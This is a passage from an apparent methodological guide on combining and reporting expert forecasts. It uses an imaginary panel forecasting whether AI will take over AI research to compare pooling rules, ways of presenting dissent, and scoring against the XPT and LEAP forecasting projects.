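When the discussion is over and members have given their final private forecasts, the organiser usually turns them into one number, which forecasters call pooling. Suppose a larger imaginary panel of twenty has considered whether AI will take over all AI research before 2029. Sixteen members say 1% and four say 30%. Depending on the rule, the group's forecast can be anything from 0.3% to 6.8%:

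| Rule | Group forecast | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| Mean | 6.8% | 2.69 | 0.070 |
| Mean after dropping the lowest 10% and highest 10% | 4.6% | 3.07 | 0.047 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | 3.87 | 0.021 |
| The same, extremised by 1.5 | 0.3% | 5.77 | 0.003 |

The last two rules work with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 1 to 99 for the sixteen and 3 to 7 for the four. Their natural logarithms are −4.60 and −0.85, which average −3.85 over the twenty members. This converts back to a probability of 2.1%. Extremising pushes a forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Here it multiplies −3.85 by 1.5 to give −5.77, or 0.3%, which is lower than any member's own forecast.

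### The price of each rule

If the four dissenters said 90% instead of 30%, the median would still be 1%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise to 3.8% and the mean to 18.8%. Trimming 10% of the forecasts from each end removes two of the four dissenters, and trimming 20% removes all four.

The geometric mean has a different weakness, which is that it is sensitive to a single forecast near zero. If one of the sixteen gave a probability of one in a million, as a sceptic did at the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the group's forecast would fall from 2.1% to 1.3%. If that person gave zero, the group's forecast would also be zero. The arithmetic mean would hardly move in either case. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes this sensitivity and adds that averaging probabilities tends to preserve disagreement.

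The mean's drawback is that it is almost seven times too high if the sixteen are right. Under the log score, replacing the median with the mean improves the score by 1.92 points when the event happens and worsens it by 0.06 when it doesn't. The mean is therefore better if such events happen more than about 3.1% of the time. Under the Brier score, the threshold is 3.9%, halfway between the median and the mean.

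These thresholds are easier to judge when restated as the chance that the dissenters are right. If the true chance is either 1% or 30%, the mean has a better expected log score than the median when there is more than a 7% chance that the four dissenters are right, and a better expected Brier score when there is more than a 10% chance. Someone who prefers the median therefore has to be very confident that the minority is wrong.

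The choice of rule can also change a decision. A precaution is worth paying for when the probability of a loss is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If a $4 billion programme would prevent a $100 billion loss, the threshold is 4%. A government would pay if it used the mean or the trimmed mean, but not if it used any of the other three.

### What the forecasts are based on

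No rule for combining forecasts is right for every panel, because the same set of forecasts can come from very different evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each common rule produces exactly the right probability.

Averaging probabilities is right when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means one city of that name and 80% if they mean the other. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. A panel divided by worldview is in a similar position. Its mean of 6.8% is correct if there is an 80% chance that the majority's model of AI progress is right and a 20% chance that the minority's is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same argument for cases where one expert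 says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener can't tell which to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives only 3.2%.

Taking the plain mean of the forecasts treats each camp's share of the panel as the probability that the camp is right. This assumption is crude even for a representative panel, and it is a bad one if the organiser invited extra dissenters to hear their arguments.

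If members have independent evidence, averaging is too timid. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and separate pieces of evidence take each of them to 80%. Someone who knew both pieces should say 94%. With a shared starting probability *π* and individual odds *o*₁ and *o*₂, the rule is:

combined odds = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − *π*)/*π*

The last term is there because both forecasts already include the starting probability, which should count only once.

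This rule can give startling results for the panel of twenty. Suppose everyone started from a base rate of 1% and the sixteen have learned nothing since, while each of the four has seen evidence that multiplied their odds by 42. If the four all saw the same unpublished result, the right answer is 30%, and the sixteen should move to that figure once they hear about the result. If the four have independent evidence, the combined probability is above 99.99%. That figure isn't credible for a real panel, because four people who follow the same field rarely have independent evidence. No formula can distinguish these cases using only the twenty numbers, so the organiser has to read the members' reasons before combining their forecasts.

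Tammet and colleagues also simulated how much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong rule, using a base-2 log score measured in bits. When two forecasters had independent evidence, averaging lost about a fifth of the possible gain over always saying 50%. When one of two alternatives held, multiplying the odds did worse than always saying 50%. In that case the geometric mean lost only 0.002 bits per question, but it loses more when some forecasts are near zero. If 6.8% is the right answer for the panel of twenty, a forecast of 2.1% loses 0.05 bits.

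### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Even if every member is perfectly calibrated, the mean of their forecasts generally isn't. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each get an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and is calibrated.

| The two forecasts | How often this occurs | Mean | How often the event happens |
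|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

When the mean is 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, so the mean is underconfident. Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that the average of two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity is never calibrated, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011). *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed the same for probabilities of events.

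Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calculates the size of the effect for a family of scores that includes the Brier score. If the mean forecasts in the example were calibrated, their average Brier score would be 0.189, but it is actually 0.131. The difference of 0.058 is twice the average variance between the two forecasts (0.029). Krüger proves that the difference is always twice the average variance when the members' own forecasts are realistic on average. Disagreement counts twice because it makes the mean less confident and, by the diversity prediction theorem, more accurate.

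The theorem describes an average over many questions, so it can't show that 6.8% is too high for this one. It also assumes that the members are calibrated. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that if experts are overconfident and hold similar views, their average may be overconfident too.

### When extremising helps

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why extremising often works. One reason is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best forecast is 99%, a careless member can be far too low but only slightly too high, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. The other reason is that sensible forecasters know they lack some information and move their answers towards 50% to allow for it. If each lacks different information, the group knows more than any of their forecasts suggests. If everyone has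 reduced their log odds to a fraction *c* of their original value, multiplying the log odds by 1/*c* undoes the reduction.

Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. The best factor for the mean was 2.4 among self-rated experts and 3.1 among non-experts, who presumably lacked more information. Extremising improved the two groups' Brier scores by 21% and 29%. It also improved the median, which supports the second explanation because errors near the ends of the scale shouldn't distort the median. But the researchers chose the factors to fit these same questions. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50%, and this omission makes extremising look better than it was.

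The project also used extremising in its tournament entries. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's best rule averaged log odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to members who had been accurate or put in more effort, and then extremised the result. This rule beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60%. The right extremising factor varies, though. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* used 1.55 in a test on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, and Baron and colleagues have found cases where the best factor is below 1 because the forecasts were already too extreme.

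Extremising is a poor choice for a panel of opposed camps. If the sixteen have read the same papers and share the same model of technological change, their agreement is closer to one opinion than sixteen separate findings. A group forecast of 0.3% makes sense only if each has separate evidence against the scenario and has allowed for not knowing the others' evidence. Extremising factors fitted to geopolitical questions may also not suit rare events. A factor of 2.4 would turn this panel's mean of 6.8% into 0.2%.

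Extremising may also move the forecast in the wrong direction. Most formulas push forecasts away from 50%, but the aim is to move them further from what people believed before they had any evidence. If the panel started from a base rate of 1%, the evidence has raised its forecast, and extremising should raise it further. Extremising away from 1% by the same factor of 1.5 raises the geometric mean from 2.1% to 3.0%, while extremising away from 50% lowers it to 0.3%.

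### A rule designed for contrarian minorities

In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024) tried to extremise without overriding informed minorities. Their rule measures whether the forecasts have a longer tail on one side than their mean and spread would suggest. A few well-informed people may have produced that tail, so the rule can move the group's forecast towards theirs. Past questions determine how far and in which direction it moves.

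The rule that adjusts for skew was tested on 462 Good Judgment Project questions, with about 500 forecasters each, and scored only on questions not used to fit it. The average Brier score was 0.098 for the simple mean, 0.061 for the extremised mean and 0.046 with the adjustment for skew. The adjusted forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 95% of the questions, compared with 91% for the extremised mean. On 500 general-knowledge statements the improvement was smaller, from 0.107 to 0.098.

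These results are good evidence that minorities in large crowds often have useful information. But the rule would lower the forecast of the panel of twenty, moving it further from the four dissenters. Powell and colleagues compare the skewness of the forecasts with that of a standard curve (a beta distribution) with the same mean and spread. The panel's skewness is 1.5, which is below the matching curve's 2.6 because forecasts with such a low mean would normally have a long upper tail. Even before the skewness adjustment, the factor of 4.8 that fitted the geopolitical data would reduce 6.8% to less than four in a million, ignoring the formula's constant term.

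Powell and colleagues also found that the more accurate rules tended to produce more extreme errors. This trade-off is reasonable in a tournament of several hundred questions, but less so for a panel whose most important question concerns a single catastrophe.

### Combining forecasts of dates

Members who forecast a date each give a full probability distribution, and there are two ways to average these distributions. Suppose half of a panel thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2027 to 2033, and the other half thinks the same of 2047 to 2053.

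The organiser can average the probabilities for each date. By the end of the period in which the earlier camp expects AGI, that camp gives 100% and the other gives 0%, so the group gives 50%. The combined forecast has two separate humps, with no probability between them. The organiser can instead average the quantiles, which are the dates by which each camp reaches a given probability. The camps' medians are 2030 and 2050, so the group's median is 2040. Their earliest dates average 2037 and their latest 2043. The group then appears certain that AGI will arrive between 2037 and 2043, a period to which neither camp gives any probability.

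*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) shows that the two methods always give the same mean but that averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.7 years with averaged quantiles and 10.1 years with averaged probabilities. Averaging quantiles did better on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) found the opposite in 49 studies in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the calibration of averaged quantiles in 28 studies and of averaged probabilities in two. Cooke's explanation is that averaging quantiles ignores how far apart the experts are. If one camp moved its forecast from the 2040s to the 2140s, the group's date would change but its stated uncertainty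 would not.

The two findings are compatible. Economists forecasting next year's growth mostly expect similar numbers, so a narrow average loses little. Many of Cooke's 530 experts were badly overconfident, and only 26% passed the same test on their own. Averaging their probabilities widened the group's range, which partly corrected the overconfidence. Krüger proves that averaging quantiles can reduce underconfidence when members are realistic, but that it doesn't preserve calibration either.

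For AGI dates, averaging probabilities is safer than averaging dates, because the camps are far apart and nobody has shown that their ranges are realistic. It also works for forecasters who think AGI may never arrive. Someone who gives it a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median date to average, but can still give a probability that it arrives by 2040.

### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

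One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 out of 100 people say yes and, on average, expect 85% to agree. The other 35 know the right answer but realise that most people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is then that about 20% will say no, but 35% actually do, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

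The method works because people's predictions allow for both possibilities. If everyone knows how the vote would split in a world where Philadelphia is the capital and in one where it isn't, the average prediction lies between those two results. The actual vote matches the result for the real world, so the correct answer gets more votes than predicted. In tests on general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

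A yes-or-no vote would not help the panel of twenty. All twenty would vote no, since even the dissenters think the takeover probably won't happen. If anyone had predicted even one yes vote, "no" would be the surprisingly popular answer.

An organiser can ask members to predict the panel's average probability instead. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* uses such predictions to identify experts who have no track record. Suppose the sixteen expect an average of 2% and the four expect 5%. The average prediction is 2.6%, well below the actual average of 6.8%. The dissenters predicted the panel's average more accurately than the majority did, which is some reason to give them more weight.

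A minority view could also be more common than the majority predicted simply because the majority had never met anyone who held it. After years of public argument, both camps may predict each other's forecasts accurately, leaving no surprise to measure. The XPT evidence would even count against the worried camp, since strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be.

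The method can be used before a question's answer is known, which makes it attractive for questions about 2100. But so far it has succeeded on questions that already had answers, which some participants knew. Nobody knows what AI will do in 2050 the way some people know Pennsylvania's capital. The predictions are best used to find members whose reasons are worth reconsidering, not to choose the group's forecast.

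### Weighting members by their record

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Experts first answer about ten questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. On twenty such questions, a calibrated expert's range should miss the true answer about twice. An expert whose range misses eight times is overconfident.

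The method scores each expert on how well the true answers fit their stated percentiles, and on how informative (narrow) their ranges are. Multiplying the two scores rewards experts who are both calibrated and precise. In the 49 studies, weighting by performance gave the highest combined score in 40, equal weights in five and averaged quantiles in four. The comparison unfairly favored performance weighting, because the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result.

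Other methods measure how much each person adds to the group. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* analyses 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events, and finds that weighting those who improved the group's forecasts beat weighting everyone equally. This is promising for minority forecasts because someone who is right when everyone else is wrong contributes more than someone who repeats the majority's correct answer. Similar methods now combine forecasts from AI models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), for example, uses each model's earlier forecasts to set its weight.

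Performance weights can increase or reduce the dissenters' influence. If the four have good records and receive 40% of the weight, the panel's mean rises from 6.8% to 12.6%. If they receive only 10%, it falls to 3.9%. Skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones, so an organiser who uses performance weights should limit how far they depart from equal weights. This keeps a few unlucky answers from removing a group's view from the combined forecast.

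### Choosing a rule

An organiser should first find out why the members still disagree. If some have evidence that others haven't seen, the organiser should ask them to share it and then collect new forecasts. If they can't share it, perhaps because it is confidential, the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine the forecasts. Extremising that mean also makes sense if the evidence really is separate, provided the organiser moves it away from the base rate and has an extremising factor that worked on similar questions.

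If the members have seen the same evidence but trust different models of how AI will develop, the organiser should average their probabilities without extremising the result (moving it closer to 0 or 1). For forecasts of dates, this means averaging the probabilities that members give to each year. The weights should reflect how likely each model is to be right. Weighting members equally is a fair starting point if the panel represents its field, and members' good records on closely related questions can justify changing the weights.

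The median and the trimmed mean are useful when the organiser suspects careless answers. Asking the people who gave those answers is better still, because they can correct a typing error, such as 30% for 3%, or explain why they meant the number. Trimming should never remove a whole group of members who have given reasons.

When the cause of the disagreement remains unclear, the mean is the best default for a scenario like this one. It does better than the median unless the dissenters are very unlikely to be right, and it doesn't assume that forecasters have separate evidence, a condition few AI panels could meet. The organiser should announce the rule before seeing any forecasts. Otherwise, someone could later pick 0.3% to make the scenario look negligible or 6.8% to make it look alarming, and present either as the panel's view.

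## Reporting the disagreement

A group forecast can't show whether the members agreed, whichever rule produced it. In the panel of ten, eight members say 2% and two say 50%, which gives a mean of 11.6%. A government would want to treat that panel differently from one whose members all say 11.6%. It could ask both sides of the divided panel for their evidence and try to work out who is right, whereas the unanimous panel has no dispute to settle.

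### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Suppose two panels forecast economic growth in 2030. On the first, half the members expect 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the other half expect 6%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On the second, everyone expects 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging the members' distributions gives both panels a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3 points, even though nobody on the first panel expects 4%.

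The law of total variance tells the panels apart. If *Y* is the outcome and *I* is a panel member picked at random, then:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *I*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *I*])

The first term is the average of the members' own variances, which measures how unsure they are individually. The second is the variance of their mean forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. For the first panel, the terms are (1² + 3²)/2 = 5 and ((2 − 4)² + (6 − 4)²)/2 = 4, so disagreement makes up 44% of the total variance of 9. For the second panel, the terms are 9 and 0.

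The law also applies to yes-or-no events, where a member's forecast of probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). In the panel of ten, the members' own uncertainty averages 0.066 and their disagreement adds 0.037, or 36% of the total.

Disagreement can grow while individual uncertainty stays the same. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) separates the two in inflation forecasts. When inflation is below the central bank's target, forecasters disagree more about where it is heading, but each remains as confident as before. The average forecaster's uncertainty alone would not show this growing disagreement.

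### What economists disagree about

A panel that forecasts several scenarios can divide the variance further. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for the three AI progress scenarios, then forecast growth and employment overall and for each scenario.

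The researchers wanted to test the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. An organiser who wants to settle the dispute should bring together people who disagree about AI progress if Cunningham is right, or people who disagree about how economies absorb new technology if he is wrong.

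These are the shares of variance for average annual growth in American GDP over the five years to 2030:

| Source of variance | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 79.7% | 83.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
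| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Disagreement accounts for only about a sixth of the variance in the economists' forecasts, and nearly all of it is about growth within a scenario. The institute concludes that Cunningham was wrong.

The 0.3% is easy to misread, because the economists disagreed a great deal about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For the rapid scenario, the figures were 6.7% or less and 20% or more. The variance calculation makes such differences look small. If half a panel says 6.7% and the other half says 20%, disagreement accounts for only 4% of the variance, even though the second half thinks the event is three times as likely.

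The choice of scenario also has little effect on the economists' growth forecasts. Their median forecast was 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% would therefore add only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. By comparison, the middle half of their forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

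LEAP's results support this explanation. When its economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice the figure in the institute's other survey. The median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys.

The method probably understates disagreement about AI progress, for three reasons:

- The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for ranges only overall and for rapid progress. One economist who is sure of slow progress and another who is sure of moderate progress might differ by 0.6 points on growth, and the method would count this as a disagreement about economics.
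- People may have pictured different AI systems when they read the same scenario. The institute acknowledges this but thinks the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.
- The researchers capped growth at 10% a year to stop outliers from dominating the variance, though some experts forecast much more. Someone who expects AI to produce 30% growth counts as if they expected 10%. The cap makes sense for describing typical disagreement, but it hides the people whose scenario is furthest from everyone else's.

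The shares also depend heavily on the question. Disagreement made up 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, most of which concern AI itself. Growth in 2030 also depends on recessions, wars and other events nobody can foresee, so individual uncertainty is larger. Individual uncertainty matters less for the share of American adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, where disagreement made up 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among AI experts.

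For growth in 2030, an organiser should therefore next convene economists who disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how long adoption will take to raise productivity. Debating the speed of AI progress would do little to bring their growth forecasts together. Neither meeting would do much about the 78.7%, because that requires better data on what AI is doing to firms. For employment in 2050, the AI experts have the most to discuss with each other. These figures don't cover human extinction or an AI takeover of AI research, so a panel on those subjects has to do its own calculation to decide who should meet.

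### Weighted branches in earthquake science

Splitting the variance shows how much people disagree, but not what the minority thinks or why. Other fields have had to publish dissent for decades, and their methods differ.

Engineers who design nuclear power stations need to know the chance of violent earthquakes that may occur less than once in 10,000 years. In the 1980s, two large studies of the eastern United States gave very different answers, partly because one expert's outlying view dominated the mean in one of them. American regulators and the power industry then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a new procedure in 1997.

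In the more thorough versions of the SSHAC process, specialists attend workshops to present the models they favour and answer questions. A separate team of evaluators judges all the models, while peer reviewers watch for bias. The evaluators aim to capture the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible views, meaning the best-supported estimate, the main alternatives and the defensible extremes. They arrange the models as branches of a logic tree and give each branch a weight, with written reasons.

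The panel of ten could do the same. Evaluators might give an 80% weight to the model in which AI research still needs people for many years, and a 20% weight to the model in which AI soon takes over. The chance of a takeover before 2029 is 2% under the first model and 50% under the second. The mean is again 11.6%, but readers can now see how credible the evaluators find the dissenters' model and what would follow if it were right. The evaluators can also give a poorly defended model little weight, so an outlier can't dominate the result just by being on the panel.

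The weights are still judgements, and evaluators who all overlook the same thing will get them wrong. Seismologists can at least check their models against records of past earthquakes. Full studies can also take years and cost millions of dollars, but an AI panel could apply the central idea cheaply by asking two or three members to weigh every model instead of defending their own.

### Named dissent in American intelligence

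American intelligence agencies name the dissenting agencies in their joint estimates. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes stated that most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, writing in the estimate that the evidence was inadequate. Most agencies also believed that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for something else, although it agreed that the nuclear programme was restarting. After the invasion, investigators found no active nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

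The Energy Department disagreed with the majority of agencies about the tubes, and its opinion deserved more weight than one vote because it employed many of the government's centrifuge specialists. A report should therefore state what the dissenters know about the subject as well as how many there are.

The public saw little of this at the time. An unclassified version released that month mentioned that some specialists doubted the centrifuge theory, but it didn't name the agencies and left out the State Department's broader dissent. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised these changes. Most people read only the shortest version of a report, so a minority scenario needs at least a sentence in that version.

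Publishing dissent doesn't help when every member makes the same mistake. No agency dissented from the estimate's judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that judgement was also wrong.

### Storylines in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) left an important risk out of the main numbers in its 2007 report because scientists couldn't agree on how to model it. The report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range excluded the possibility that ice sheets would start flowing into the sea much faster. The IPCC disclosed the exclusion, but readers could easily take the range as complete. In *Science* that year, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that the IPCC had played down such risks by emphasising consensus, and that assessments should explore extreme outcomes and disagreements between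 experts more fully.

For very high emissions, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. It separately described a storyline in which Antarctic ice shelves break up early, the ice behind them collapses, and the rise could approach two metres. The IPCC labelled this a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome and drew it as a dashed line on its chart, apart from the main projections.

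This reports the scenario without widening the main range to include it, but the IPCC did not assign the storyline a probability. An engineer designing a flood barrier to last a century would make different choices if the chance were 5% than if it were 0.1%.

### How two AI assessments handle disagreement

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN's new scientific panel on AI with the IPCC. The panel, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), has 40 members and a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. It describes its first report, published in July 2026, as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point.

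Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this obscures disagreements the panel should have shown. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its rules for handling minority positions.

The criticism applies to some parts of the report more than others. The economics chapter does present conflicting estimates. In one, AI raises productivity by less than 1% over ten years; in another, output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply. But the panel gives no probabilities for these outcomes. The chapter on AI's future lists self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration" of technology as long-term developments, without a date or a probability. Readers can't tell whether two of the 40 members expect this or 38 do, and in this case the members whose views are missing from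 the consensus text may be sceptics.

The UN panel also oversimplifies the study of economists. It concludes in a footnote that experts are debating how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances. The 0.3% can't support this, because the economists gave such different probabilities for slow progress. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth by 2030, but the economists forecast that figure for all productivity growth, which was already about 1% a year.

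The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has time to adopt better rules before its next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the page for its *Preliminary Report*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes. The proposal would also let two-thirds of the council change the report's wording, which makes the footnotes even more important, because that majority could otherwise remove a minority's view from the report.

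The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not put its wording to a vote. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, receives only technical feedback from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, so a country's place on the panel doesn't mean that it endorses the conclusions. Under the procedures published for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), as the series was first called, the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and may note dissenting views when differences remain.

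The January 2025 edition, for example, reported that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but was serious enough to deserve attention. All three views remain visible, but a minister can't tell how many experts hold each one or what "modest" means. A chart of individual probabilities would show both.

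### Whether publishing dissent gives weak views too much standing

Some scientists worry, with good evidence, that publishing dissent makes poor arguments look respectable. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They found that about half the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although scientists overwhelmingly supported the human explanation. In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler told people exactly how many experts took each side of various questions. When he added one comment from each side, people became worse at distinguishing near-consensus from real controversy. Reporting how many experts hold each view therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

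Companies can also exploit the habit of reporting both sides, as tobacco firms did when they funded efforts to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. AI companies have a financial interest in forecasts of both AI's abilities and its risks. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to publish its members' interests, and a report on minority scenarios should also publish the interests of the people who support those scenarios.

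The comparison with climate coverage is limited because newspapers gave equal space to a claim that researchers had tested for decades, while nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI. Leaving out a minority view is riskier when the majority has so little evidence that it is right.

A panel can lower the risk of false balance by asking dissenters to give a probability for their scenario, explain how it would come about and list the early signs they expect. The report should state how many members disagree, then give their reasons, then the majority's reply. The space given to the scenario should be in proportion to its support and its consequences, which will usually mean much less than half.

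### A model entry

An entry for the panel of ten might look like this. The forecasts come from the earlier examples, and the other details are also imaginary.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | AI takes over all AI research before 2029 |
| Probability | Median 2%, mean 11.6%; eight members say 2% and two say 50% |
| Who thinks it likely | Two of ten: an engineer who trains models and owns shares in an AI company, and an academic who studies automated research and has no financial interest |
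| Their reasons | AI already runs most experiments at the engineer's company, and the length of the projects it can complete keeps doubling |
| The majority's reply | AI does best where a computer can check the result; choosing what to study will still need people |
| Early sign | AI completes a month-long research project unaided by the end of 2027 |
| Forecasts after "yes" | The eight would say 5.8% and the two would say 75% |
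| Forecasts after "no" | The eight would say 0.3% and the two would say 12.5% |
| What to do differently | Hire inspectors now and start drafting a licensing law |
| Next review | January 2028 |

The advice on what to do differently comes from checking whether each measure is worth its cost at each side's probability. Suppose a team of inspectors would cost $20 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage if the scenario happened. The team is worth paying for if the probability is above 0.4%, so both the majority, at 2%, and the dissenters, at 50%, should support it. A licensing system that cost $500 million and prevented another $5 billion of damage would need a probability above 10%. It is worth paying for at the dissenters' probability or the mean of 11.6%, but not at the majority's.

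From the entry, the government can see that it can hire the inspectors without settling the dispute, but that the case for licensing depends on who is right. If a licensing system takes 18 months to set up, a government that waited for the early sign and started in January 2028 would finish in the middle of 2029, after the scenario's deadline. To be ready in time, the government would have to draft the law before it knew who was right, and could abandon the draft if the sign failed to appear.

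## Scoring the scenarios and deciding which to drop

The model entry sets its next review for January 2028. By then the panel will know whether an AI system completed the month-long project, and it will have to decide whether to give the scenario more weight, give it less weight or drop it. Two real projects, the XPT and LEAP, can already compare some of their forecasts with what happened.

### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

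By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The biggest surprises concerned AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to the results AI actually achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
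| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters were further off. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, where experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The group that expected faster change was therefore more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

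Across all 38 questions, these errors roughly cancelled out. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

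An organiser should score both formulas alongside the members, since a member who forecasts less accurately than a straight-line trend has not yet shown much insight. But a minority scenario usually describes a break in the trend, and when most questions cover uneventful outcomes, anyone who expects nothing unusual will score well. It helps to keep a separate score for the questions on which the camps disagreed.

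### A prize problem solved but not resolved

LEAP asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For 2040, the median expert forecast was 60%.

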